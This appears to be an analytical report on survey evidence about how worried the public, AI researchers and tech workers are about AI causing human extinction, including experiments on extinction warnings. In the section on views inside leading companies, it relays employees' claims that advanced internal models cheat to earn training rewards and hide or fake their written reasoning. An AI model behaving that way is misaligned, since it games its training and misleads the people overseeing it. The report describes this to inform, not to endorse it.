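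*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports another AP-NORC result from the same autumn that looks very different: eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. Respondents could agree without giving up any other priority, so the result does not show how they rank AI against other concerns, despite the word "prioritise". The same proportion also wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers.

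### Why so few believers make AI a priority

The limit of two issues applied equally to everyone, so it cannot fully explain why voters who expected extinction named AI hardly more often than those who did not. It may also be that some people do not hold the belief very firmly, some think the danger is far off, and some see nothing that they or the government could do.

There is fairly good evidence that many people hold their beliefs about what could cause human extinction loosely. In 2023, about a quarter of YouGov's respondents called extinction by alien invasion at least somewhat likely, but when YouGov asked in 2025 for up to three of the most likely causes, only 2% chose aliens. For AI, the figures were 44% and 16%. Choosing other causes does not prove that anyone's earlier answer was insincere, and the two samples were taken more than two years apart. Still, the figure for AI fell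 proportionally less than the figure for aliens, which suggests that more of the belief about AI is sincere.

Timing also matters for some people. In its April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. More than half of that 22% therefore did not think it that likely within ten years. People who think the danger is decades away can reasonably vote on current problems such as food prices. The Argument's question, as Jain reported it, gave no date, so its 27% may include many people who hold this view.

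Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs favoured a version of this explanation, arguing that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain also recalled that opinion turned against Republicans more than earlier polls had predicted after the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022. Yank-Jacobs worried that AI would become important to voters in the same way, through a crisis.

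CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed having data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, built in their community. A separate poll cited by EconoTimes put opposition at 72%. Because data centres are nearby and visible, this opposition is consistent with the idea that nearness raises salience, but it doesn't establish it. The polls asked about data centres directly, and 72% is almost the same as the 73% who told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about a threat to human survival. To show that nearness raises salience, a pollster would have to ask people to rank data centres and extinction alongside the economy and find that data centres ranked higher than extinction.

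The evidence on whether people feel able to act is mixed. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it in daily life, while expecting extinction was less strongly linked to worry. Its researchers suggested that people can imagine losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, and may also feel more able to do something about job loss. They acknowledged a simpler possible explanation, that a question about harm in general covers every kind of worry at once.

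When Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards for AI companies in September 2026, 86% supported them, which implies that few people think nothing is worth trying. But supporters may still see no way to bring about such standards by voting. If the candidates in a race say much the same about AI, or say nothing, even a voter who is frightened of it can't use the issue to choose between them.

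The polls can separate loosely held belief from the other two explanations, at least roughly, because answers change a lot with the wording, as loosely held ones should. They can't show whether people rank AI low because extinction seems far off or because they feel powerless to prevent it. Either would produce high figures on direct questions and low ones in rankings, even among people whose belief is firm. A pollster could test this by asking the same people how sure they are that AI will cause extinction, when they expect it and whether anything could prevent it, then comparing how often people who gave different answers name AI as a top issue.

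## Which members of the public worry most

The clearest divide among Americans is political. In YouGov's polls, concern that AI would end the human race rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%). Differences by sex, age, education, income and religion are mostly smaller. Pollsters have measured many of these differences only in attitudes to AI in general, which are a poor guide to worry about extinction, because some groups that like AI more than average are no less likely to think it could kill everyone.

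### The political divide

Figures for groups like these are less certain than a poll's headline result, because a few unusual respondents can shift a small group's figure further. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the August 2025 poll on the likeliest causes of extinction, the margin was 3.8 points for all 1,128 respondents, but only 286 of them were Republicans. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so if weighting affected Republicans as much as everyone else, their margin was about twice as wide:

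margin = 3.8 × √(1,128 / 286) = 3.8 × 1.986 ≈ 7.5 points

If YouGov interviewed similar numbers of liberals in 2023 and 2026, chance is an unlikely explanation for the 19-point rise among them, since the threshold is roughly 11 points. But YouGov draws a new sample for each poll, so the rise does not show that 19% of liberals changed their minds. Some people who were already worried may have started calling themselves liberal.

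Most of the partisan split seems to be recent. Earlier studies tended to find conservatives more apprehensive about AI, according to the literature review in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026). An October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin-Madison found almost no difference between the parties, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans giving AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late September, YouGov found 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

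These three polls asked different questions about AI in general, so the wording may explain part of the gap's growth from 2 points to 5 to 24. Results on extinction between 2023 and September 2026 are sparser. In February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*. In August 2025, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to pick AI as a likely cause of extinction, by 18% to 12%. That gap is small enough to be chance. It may also have arisen because respondents could pick only three causes, and 56% of Democrats used a pick on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

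### Why liberals may have become more worried

One explanation is that voters without a settled view of a new subject often adopt the position of politicians they trust. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump had resisted slowing AI down for fear that China would gain an advantage. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead of other countries in Politico's September poll, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). If Trump's stance reassured conservatives while the September warnings alarmed them, the two effects could have cancelled out and left their concern at 44%.

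The rise among liberals is harder to explain this way. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, described Democrats turning anxiety about AI into a campaign theme, but their report came out on 30 October, weeks after YouGov's September result. Those politicians may have been following their voters. The public also didn't strongly associate the issue with either party. In an April Fox News poll, voters said Democrats would handle AI better than Republicans by only 51% to 46%, and Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

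Republican voters were also hearing conflicting messages about AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI from Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with those from the AI investor Marc Andreessen. Trump voters in Republican states also favoured candidates who would regulate AI companies. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) identified several things that could make AI a partisan issue, such as lawmakers defining the problem differently or preferring different policy tools. They surveyed 129 state legislators, so their work helps explain how politicians might divide over AI but can't show that voters followed them.

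Another possibility is that liberals have come to distrust technology companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. Axios (2026) reported that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026 and had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. The timing fits, but distrust could raise or lower concern. A person who distrusts OpenAI may expect it to lose control of its models, or may dismiss talk of extinction as advertising. Anthropic, whose staff gave some of the bluntest warnings in September, had a gap of only 1 point in May.

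The third explanation is opposition to the Trump administration's AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties disagreed much more about the government's conduct (a 22-point gap) than about whether AI would affect the country badly (a 5-point gap).

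Democrats' answers also seem to depend on how a question describes the government's role. *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute. One question described safety testing as something the federal government was already doing with AI companies, and 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported it. In another question, the same voters were told that some leaders in the executive branch wanted to focus on helping American companies innovate quickly. Given a choice between that approach and more government review of models before release, 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose review. The questions differed in other ways too, but some Democrats seem to have been reacting to the administration as well as to the idea of testing.

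Opposition to the administration is the explanation with the most evidence, but nearly all of that evidence is about policy. A Democrat can want stricter rules because of job losses or deepfakes without thinking about extinction. The explanations also overlap, because a voter who dislikes Trump may distrust companies that seem close to his administration and listen to politicians who criticise both.

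### How little personal traits predict

Looking at one trait at a time can be misleading. Younger adults use AI more than older ones, for instance, so a difference in worry between age groups may come from AI use rather than age. Researchers therefore use regression to estimate how much each trait matters when the others stay the same.

*What's scaring people about AI?*, written by Travis M. for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, reports a survey of 403 people in the United States in October 2025. They rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 to 4, including deepfakes, job losses, autonomous weapons and the gradual surrender of control to AI. The researchers averaged each person's ratings and used a regression to try to predict that average from twelve traits: age, gender, education, knowledge of AI, three measures of political outlook, social class, income, how urban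 their area was, religiosity and spirituality.

The twelve traits together explained 8% of the variation in concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual had detectable effects, and both were small. Guessing each person's level of concern from all twelve traits would give a typical error 96% as large as guessing the average for everyone (√(1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.96). Part of this small improvement is probably luck, because in a sample of 403, twelve irrelevant traits would explain about 3% of the variation on average.

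The study has limits as evidence about extinction. The sample was small, and the regression predicted the average of 16 concerns, most of them about lesser harms. The three political measures overlap, which makes it harder to detect a separate association for any one of them. But Travis M. also checked each concern separately. Worry about surrendering control to AI, the concern closest to the warnings of September 2026, had no appreciable correlation with any trait. Conservatism correlated appreciably with only two concerns, inequality and bias, and conservatives worried slightly less about both.

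Travis M. collected the data before most of the political split appeared, so politics would probably explain more now. It still wouldn't explain much. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, of whom 61% and 44% are concerned about extinction. The average is 52.5%, and the share of the variation that ideology explains is

0.17² / (4 × 0.525 × 0.475) = 0.029, or about 3%

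The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives would matter a great deal in an election, but it hardly helps predict what a particular person thinks. Almost four in ten liberals did not say they were concerned, and more than four in ten conservatives did.

### Sex, age, education, income and religion

The table separates worry about extinction from worry about AI in general. The last column shows the results of the Clearer Thinking regression, which apply to worry about AI in general.

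| Trait | Picked AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov, August 2025) | AI in general | Did the trait matter with the others held constant? (Travis M.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women 17%, men 16% | Top two ratings for risk to society: women 51%, men 45% (Eom and colleagues) | Yes, slightly |
| Age | 18–29: 21%; 30–44: 18%; 45–64: 15%; 65 and over: 11% | Top two ratings for risk to society: 18–25: 57%; 65 and over: 44% (Eom and colleagues) | No |
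| Education | No breakdown | Top two ratings for risk to society: high school or less 48%, four-year degree or more 48% (Eom and colleagues) | No |
| Household income | Under $50,000: 15%; $100,000 or more: 21% | Favourable view of AI: 54% of voters with $100,000 or more (Fox News) | No |
| Religion | No breakdown | Favourable view of AI: 52% of Catholic voters (Fox News) | Spirituality slightly, religiosity no |

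Women are warier of AI than men, but YouGov found no real difference between them on extinction. Women are also warier of AI in Britain. The pollster Opinium surveyed 2,000 people across the UK in April for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), and 18% of women agreed that AI was positive for humanity, compared with 30% of men. In Travis M.'s study, women were also somewhat more concerned about autonomous weapons, the most obviously lethal concern the study described.

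The age difference is clearer, because young adults were more worried about both AI in general and extinction. The 10-point gap on extinction between the youngest and oldest groups is slightly larger than the gap of up to about 8 points that chance would usually produce in groups of these sizes. YouGov's first poll in April 2023 also suggested that younger people were more concerned.

Many researchers have reported the opposite pattern for AI in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, concluded that younger people, men and the better educated are more positive about AI. Both patterns could be true, because someone can like using AI and still fear what it will do to society. Eom and colleagues found that adults aged 26 to 35 were the most likely of any age group to consider AI highly beneficial, but also more likely than older adults to consider it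 highly risky. Age itself may not be the cause, since Travis M. found no reliable effect of age after controlling for the other traits.

King's College London found that 43% of British university students considered AI positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public, but the two groups were about equally worried about the economic effects of job losses (68% and 69%). Students are mostly young, so their greater optimism may reflect age rather than education. In the United States, Eom and colleagues found that people with and without degrees gave almost identical risk ratings.

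People with higher incomes tend to like AI more, but they were no less likely to expect extinction from it. In YouGov's poll they were more likely to pick AI as a cause of extinction, although the 6-point gap, between groups of 242 and 450 people, could easily be chance. The least evidence is about religion. Fox News reported Catholics' views of AI in general, and Travis M. found that spiritual people were slightly more concerned on average. The link was strongest for autonomous weapons, with a correlation of 0.25, so spirituality accounted for about 6% of the variation in that concern.

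Comparing many groups also produces some gaps by chance. In YouGov's August 2025 breakdown, the largest gap for AI was between regions, and there is no obvious reason for it. In the Northeast, 25% of people picked AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% in the West. If a researcher compares twenty pairs of groups that do not really differ, about one pair will probably show a gap larger than the margin of error.

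### People who use AI

In 2023, the people who used AI most were the most worried about extinction. YouGov found that 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, MarketingProfs reported that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of adults overall.

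On AI in general, however, people who use it more tend to worry less. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users. A year earlier, YouGov found that 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one.

People who use AI may see more clearly how useful it is and how powerful it could become. People who tried AI early in 2023 may also have already been interested in arguments about superintelligence. By 2026, about four in five Americans had used AI in the past month, so its users were a much less unusual group, and the old result on extinction may no longer hold.

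People also move between these groups because of their opinions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer 2026. The share of non-users who expected a bad effect rose from 46% to 54%, while the share of heavy users who did fell from 34% to 29%. Among all respondents, the share changed little, from 42% to 39%. If people who disliked AI stopped using it, their move to the non-user group would have widened the gap between the groups even if nobody changed their mind.

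None of these comparisons controls for other traits. Younger adults use AI more and seem more worried about extinction, so age may explain some of the 2023 gap. For attitudes to AI in general, controlling for age would probably widen the gap between users and non-users, because young adults use AI more than older people but view it more negatively.

### Differences between countries

When pollsters have asked people in several Western countries the same question about extinction, the answers have differed little between countries. The share choosing AI in YouGov's ranking of extinction causes varied by no more than 7 percentage points, as did the share naming AI in response to the Existential Risk Observatory's open-ended question.

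The closest thing to a comparison of public concern beyond the West is a study of preferences for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in countries with a range of political and economic conditions to choose between hypothetical policies, and found broadly similar preferences. It compared AI with nuclear energy, where support for regulation has responded strongly to perceived risks and prominent events. But a poll about regulation would not reveal if voters in one country supported strict rules because they feared unemployment, while voters in another did so because they feared losing control of AI.

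## How worried AI researchers and technology workers are

AI researchers as a group seem to be less worried about extinction than the public. In 2023 the median researcher put the chance of extinction from AI, or something similarly bad, at 5%, while the median American put the chance of extinction at about 15%. People who have worked in the technology industry answer much like everyone else. AI safety specialists and some employees of the leading AI companies are far more worried, but they make up a small part of the field and surveys reach few of them.

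### The chance researchers give

The best-known figure comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research organisation in California, ran in autumn 2023. It invited roughly 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each participant received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

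| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A minority with very high answers pulled up the means, as in Rethink Priorities' poll of the public. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was therefore not unusually high, but he gave it for the next decade, while these questions allowed a century or longer.

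Researchers gave a higher chance of extinction from losing control of AI than from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. The gap between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. Despite their technical training, researchers seem to commit the same conjunction fallacy that appeared in YouGov's poll of the public.

About 68% of these researchers thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly. Almost half of that 68% still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance.

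Researchers also gave these answers when they expected much slower progress. They thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Researchers who thought they had decades to make AI safe might now give a higher probability of extinction.

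### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London asked a broader group of researchers an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. It analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open-ended question.

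Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, the team's term for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. Some of those people may have been thinking of extinction, since loss of control is its cause in many of the warnings. Even if all of them were, the combined share would be at most 7.4%.

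In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, one of the team's own accounts of the survey, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because respondents could name only one worry.

For the same reason, a median extinction probability of 5% is compatible with 3% of people naming extinction as their top worry. If every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but was certain that AI would fill elections with false stories, the median would be 5%, and perhaps nobody would name extinction as their main worry. Researchers' actual views vary more than this, but 86% of those whom Grace and colleagues asked about false information thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

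It is still a little odd that so few researchers rank extinction first among their worries, given the 5% estimate. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths averages out to 400 million deaths, so anyone who ranked their worries by expected harm would probably put extinction first. Part of the 5% is for disempowerment, which people could survive, but that doesn't fully explain the ranking. Researchers may worry more about harms that are near and likely, or they may not hold the 5% very firmly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Most American voters who expect extinction from AI do not make it a priority either.

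The London survey is also old for this field. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that it closed before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

### Objections to the surveys

Most of the researchers the two teams invited did not reply. About 14% of those AI Impacts invited reached the end of its survey, and about 5% of those the London team invited completed theirs. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6% for the London survey, which counts everyone who started it. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, defended it in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by comparing its 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey. But the 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% appears to count only the responses the London team kept for analysis.

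Surveys of the public, like surveys of experts, can have low response rates. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* gives a cumulative response rate of 3% for one of its surveys of US adults, after accounting for people who declined to join its panel or later left. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't.

Critics of the AI Impacts survey think its questions and its mix of respondents may exaggerate how worried researchers are. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them reflected the views of people who already feared extinction, and some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at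 everything. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

Grace responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Her best evidence is the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have joined to raise an alarm, and their median answer was also 5%. This does not account for people like Dietterich, who left after reading the questions, but Grace estimates that only about 15% of those who looked at the questions did so.

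Critics have also objected to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from backers of effective altruism who had also supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Grace replied that money for such work was easy to find, so there was little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of it was spent on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The London team has a viewpoint too, and in its paper it urges policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Each team chose a question that suited its outlook, and neither had to distort the answers to get a striking result.

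The objections to the survey's wording are harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace acknowledges that her survey combined extinction with disempowerment, so it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction. She sees some evidence that it is only a small part, since several respondents wrote about other outcomes. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity therefore probably overstated what researchers believed.

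People can also give very different probabilities depending on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median estimate of 5%. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, the estimate fell about 750,000-fold, to roughly 1 in 15 million, when the question asked for a "1-in-X" chance and gave examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning.

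Grace doubts that this undermines the researchers' answers. She argues that someone who meant a tiny number but felt obliged to enter a whole percentage would naturally put 0 or 1, and respondents who had thought more about the subject did not give lower figures. Yet the people who used percentages in the 2023 experiment didn't settle on 0 or 1 either. The experiment is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, but it doesn't show which figure is closer to what people believe, because the examples of rare events may have pulled the other answers down just as misleadingly.

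### Familiarity with safety research

If experts disagree partly because some have never encountered the arguments, those who know more about safety research should be more concerned. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested this on 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to PhD students, a few LinkedIn contacts and other members of his Cambridge AI safety fellowship.

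Respondents rated how well they knew several technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is central to the argument for extinction risk, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

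Field's groups also differed sharply on whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship. People who choose a career in AI safety were probably worried before they learned its vocabulary, so the link between knowing the vocabulary and being worried does not show that reading about safety makes researchers more afraid. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents, which suggests that any such effect is modest.

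Many of Field's respondents held views that fit neither camp. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were overstated. Since these figures total 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can think the most extreme warnings go too far and still want colleagues to take the subject seriously.

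### Catastrophes short of extinction

Experts give much higher probabilities for lesser disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which panelists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In three rounds, the panel rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years.

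The panel gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no new measures against them. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and copying itself. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%.

These estimates are for "catastrophic" harm, which is broader than extinction. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. The internet takeover that Amodei feared, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would qualify even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants gave extinction from AI about a 3% chance this century. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence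 over the analysis.

### Researchers and the public compared

The closest comparison on extinction is between Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers and Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll of the public. The researchers were asked about a longer period (the next 100 years, rather than up to 2100), and their question included disempowerment as well as extinction. Both differences should have raised their estimates, yet their median was a third of the public's. Some of the gap may come from how the public uses percentages, but it is still evidence that researchers as a whole are not more frightened than the public.

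Researchers are also much more positive than the public about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared the views of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts, surveyed between August and October 2024. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The table shows these results alongside those of other surveys that asked both groups similar questions.

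| Question | Researchers, experts or technology workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction from AI | 5%, including disempowerment (Grace and colleagues) | 15% (Rethink Priorities) |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 43% (YouGov) | 41% (YouGov) |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 28%, UK (O'Donovan and colleagues) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% (Pew Research Center) | 51% (Pew Research Center) |
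| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% (Pew Research Center) | 56% (Pew Research Center) |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% (Pew Research Center) | 66% (Pew Research Center) |
| Fear too little government regulation more than too much | 56% (Pew Research Center) | About 60% (Pew Research Center) |

Experts and the public differ most on whether AI will benefit people and least on whether anyone will keep it in check. In an interview with Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam discussed surveys in which 51% of experts, but only 13% of the public, would trust AI with important decisions. That question is closer to the issue of losing control of AI than most of Pew's, and the answers suggest that the public is more wary than experts of handing power to AI.

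The gap does not seem to depend on the choice of topics. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to rate possible effects of AI from a list of 71, including "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts generally saw less risk and more benefit than the public did.

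However, researchers who are optimistic about AI's benefits can also be quite worried about its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Many of these scientists would look like optimists in a survey that asked only whether AI is good or bad on balance.

### Technology workers

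In early 2026, YouGov polled 2,177 adults about the possibility of "a technology", rather than AI, ending the human race. Of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults. The difference is well within the margin of error.

Technology workers were also more likely to have an opinion, and 51% were not concerned, compared with 45% of all adults. Among people who gave a definite answer, 46% of technology workers and 48% of all adults were concerned, so the small difference in the headline figures disappears.

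Among technology workers, 54% thought it likely that a technology would eventually become more intelligent than people, compared with 46% of all adults. But the technology industry includes people who sell phones and maintain payroll software, and few of them will have worked on advanced AI.

### Views inside the leading companies

The most alarming accounts come from journalists' sources and individual employees, including Hubinger and Coxon. In November 2026, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

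Her sources gave technical reasons. More capable models are better at earning their training rewards by cheating. Developers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or produce a misleading version of it. Several employees also thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

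OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

This is reporting rather than a survey, so "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. A model can also be too dangerous to release because it would help criminals break into computers, even if it doesn't threaten everyone's life. Even some of the starkest warnings are about outcomes short of extinction. Axios quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a permanent loss of control if developers built superintelligence without better alignment, and said "most people could die" in that case.

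Surveys of researchers can't confirm or refute these accounts because they include few people who work on the most advanced models. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The industry researchers surveyed are, if anything, less worried than academics. They were more likely to say in the London survey that the public worries too much, and in Pew's survey 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 60% at universities. Both surveys date from 2024, and "industry" covers far more than the few companies that build the most powerful models.

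None of these surveys reports investors' views separately, so they can't show whether people with money in AI companies fear extinction more or less than researchers do. Public statements by a few prominent investors can't settle this either, because investors who choose to speak may not be typical.

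## Experiments on how people respond to warnings of extinction

Reading that AI could kill everyone makes people somewhat more worried about extinction, and does not seem to make them less worried about the harm AI is already doing. But when researchers asked Americans which messages would move them to act, warnings about jobs and children did better than warnings of extinction. The best of this evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so the message is the most likely reason for any difference between the groups' answers. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether people take a warning of extinction more seriously from a professor than from the head of an AI company.

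### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of the 2023 letters thought talk of extinction would distract from problems such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments on 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from the survey site Prolific, and nobody took part twice.

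Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

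Participants then rated existential dangers, present harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's capability, meaning how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. That wording mixes up what AI could do with what it probably will do. In May, they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June, they asked all three questions.

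The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, some would probably have seemed to succeed by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
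|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability of existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability of existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability of present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
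| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines most clearly increased the belief that AI could cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. This is a modest effect for five headlines in a row about threats to humanity, equivalent to one person in four moving up one point and nobody else changing.

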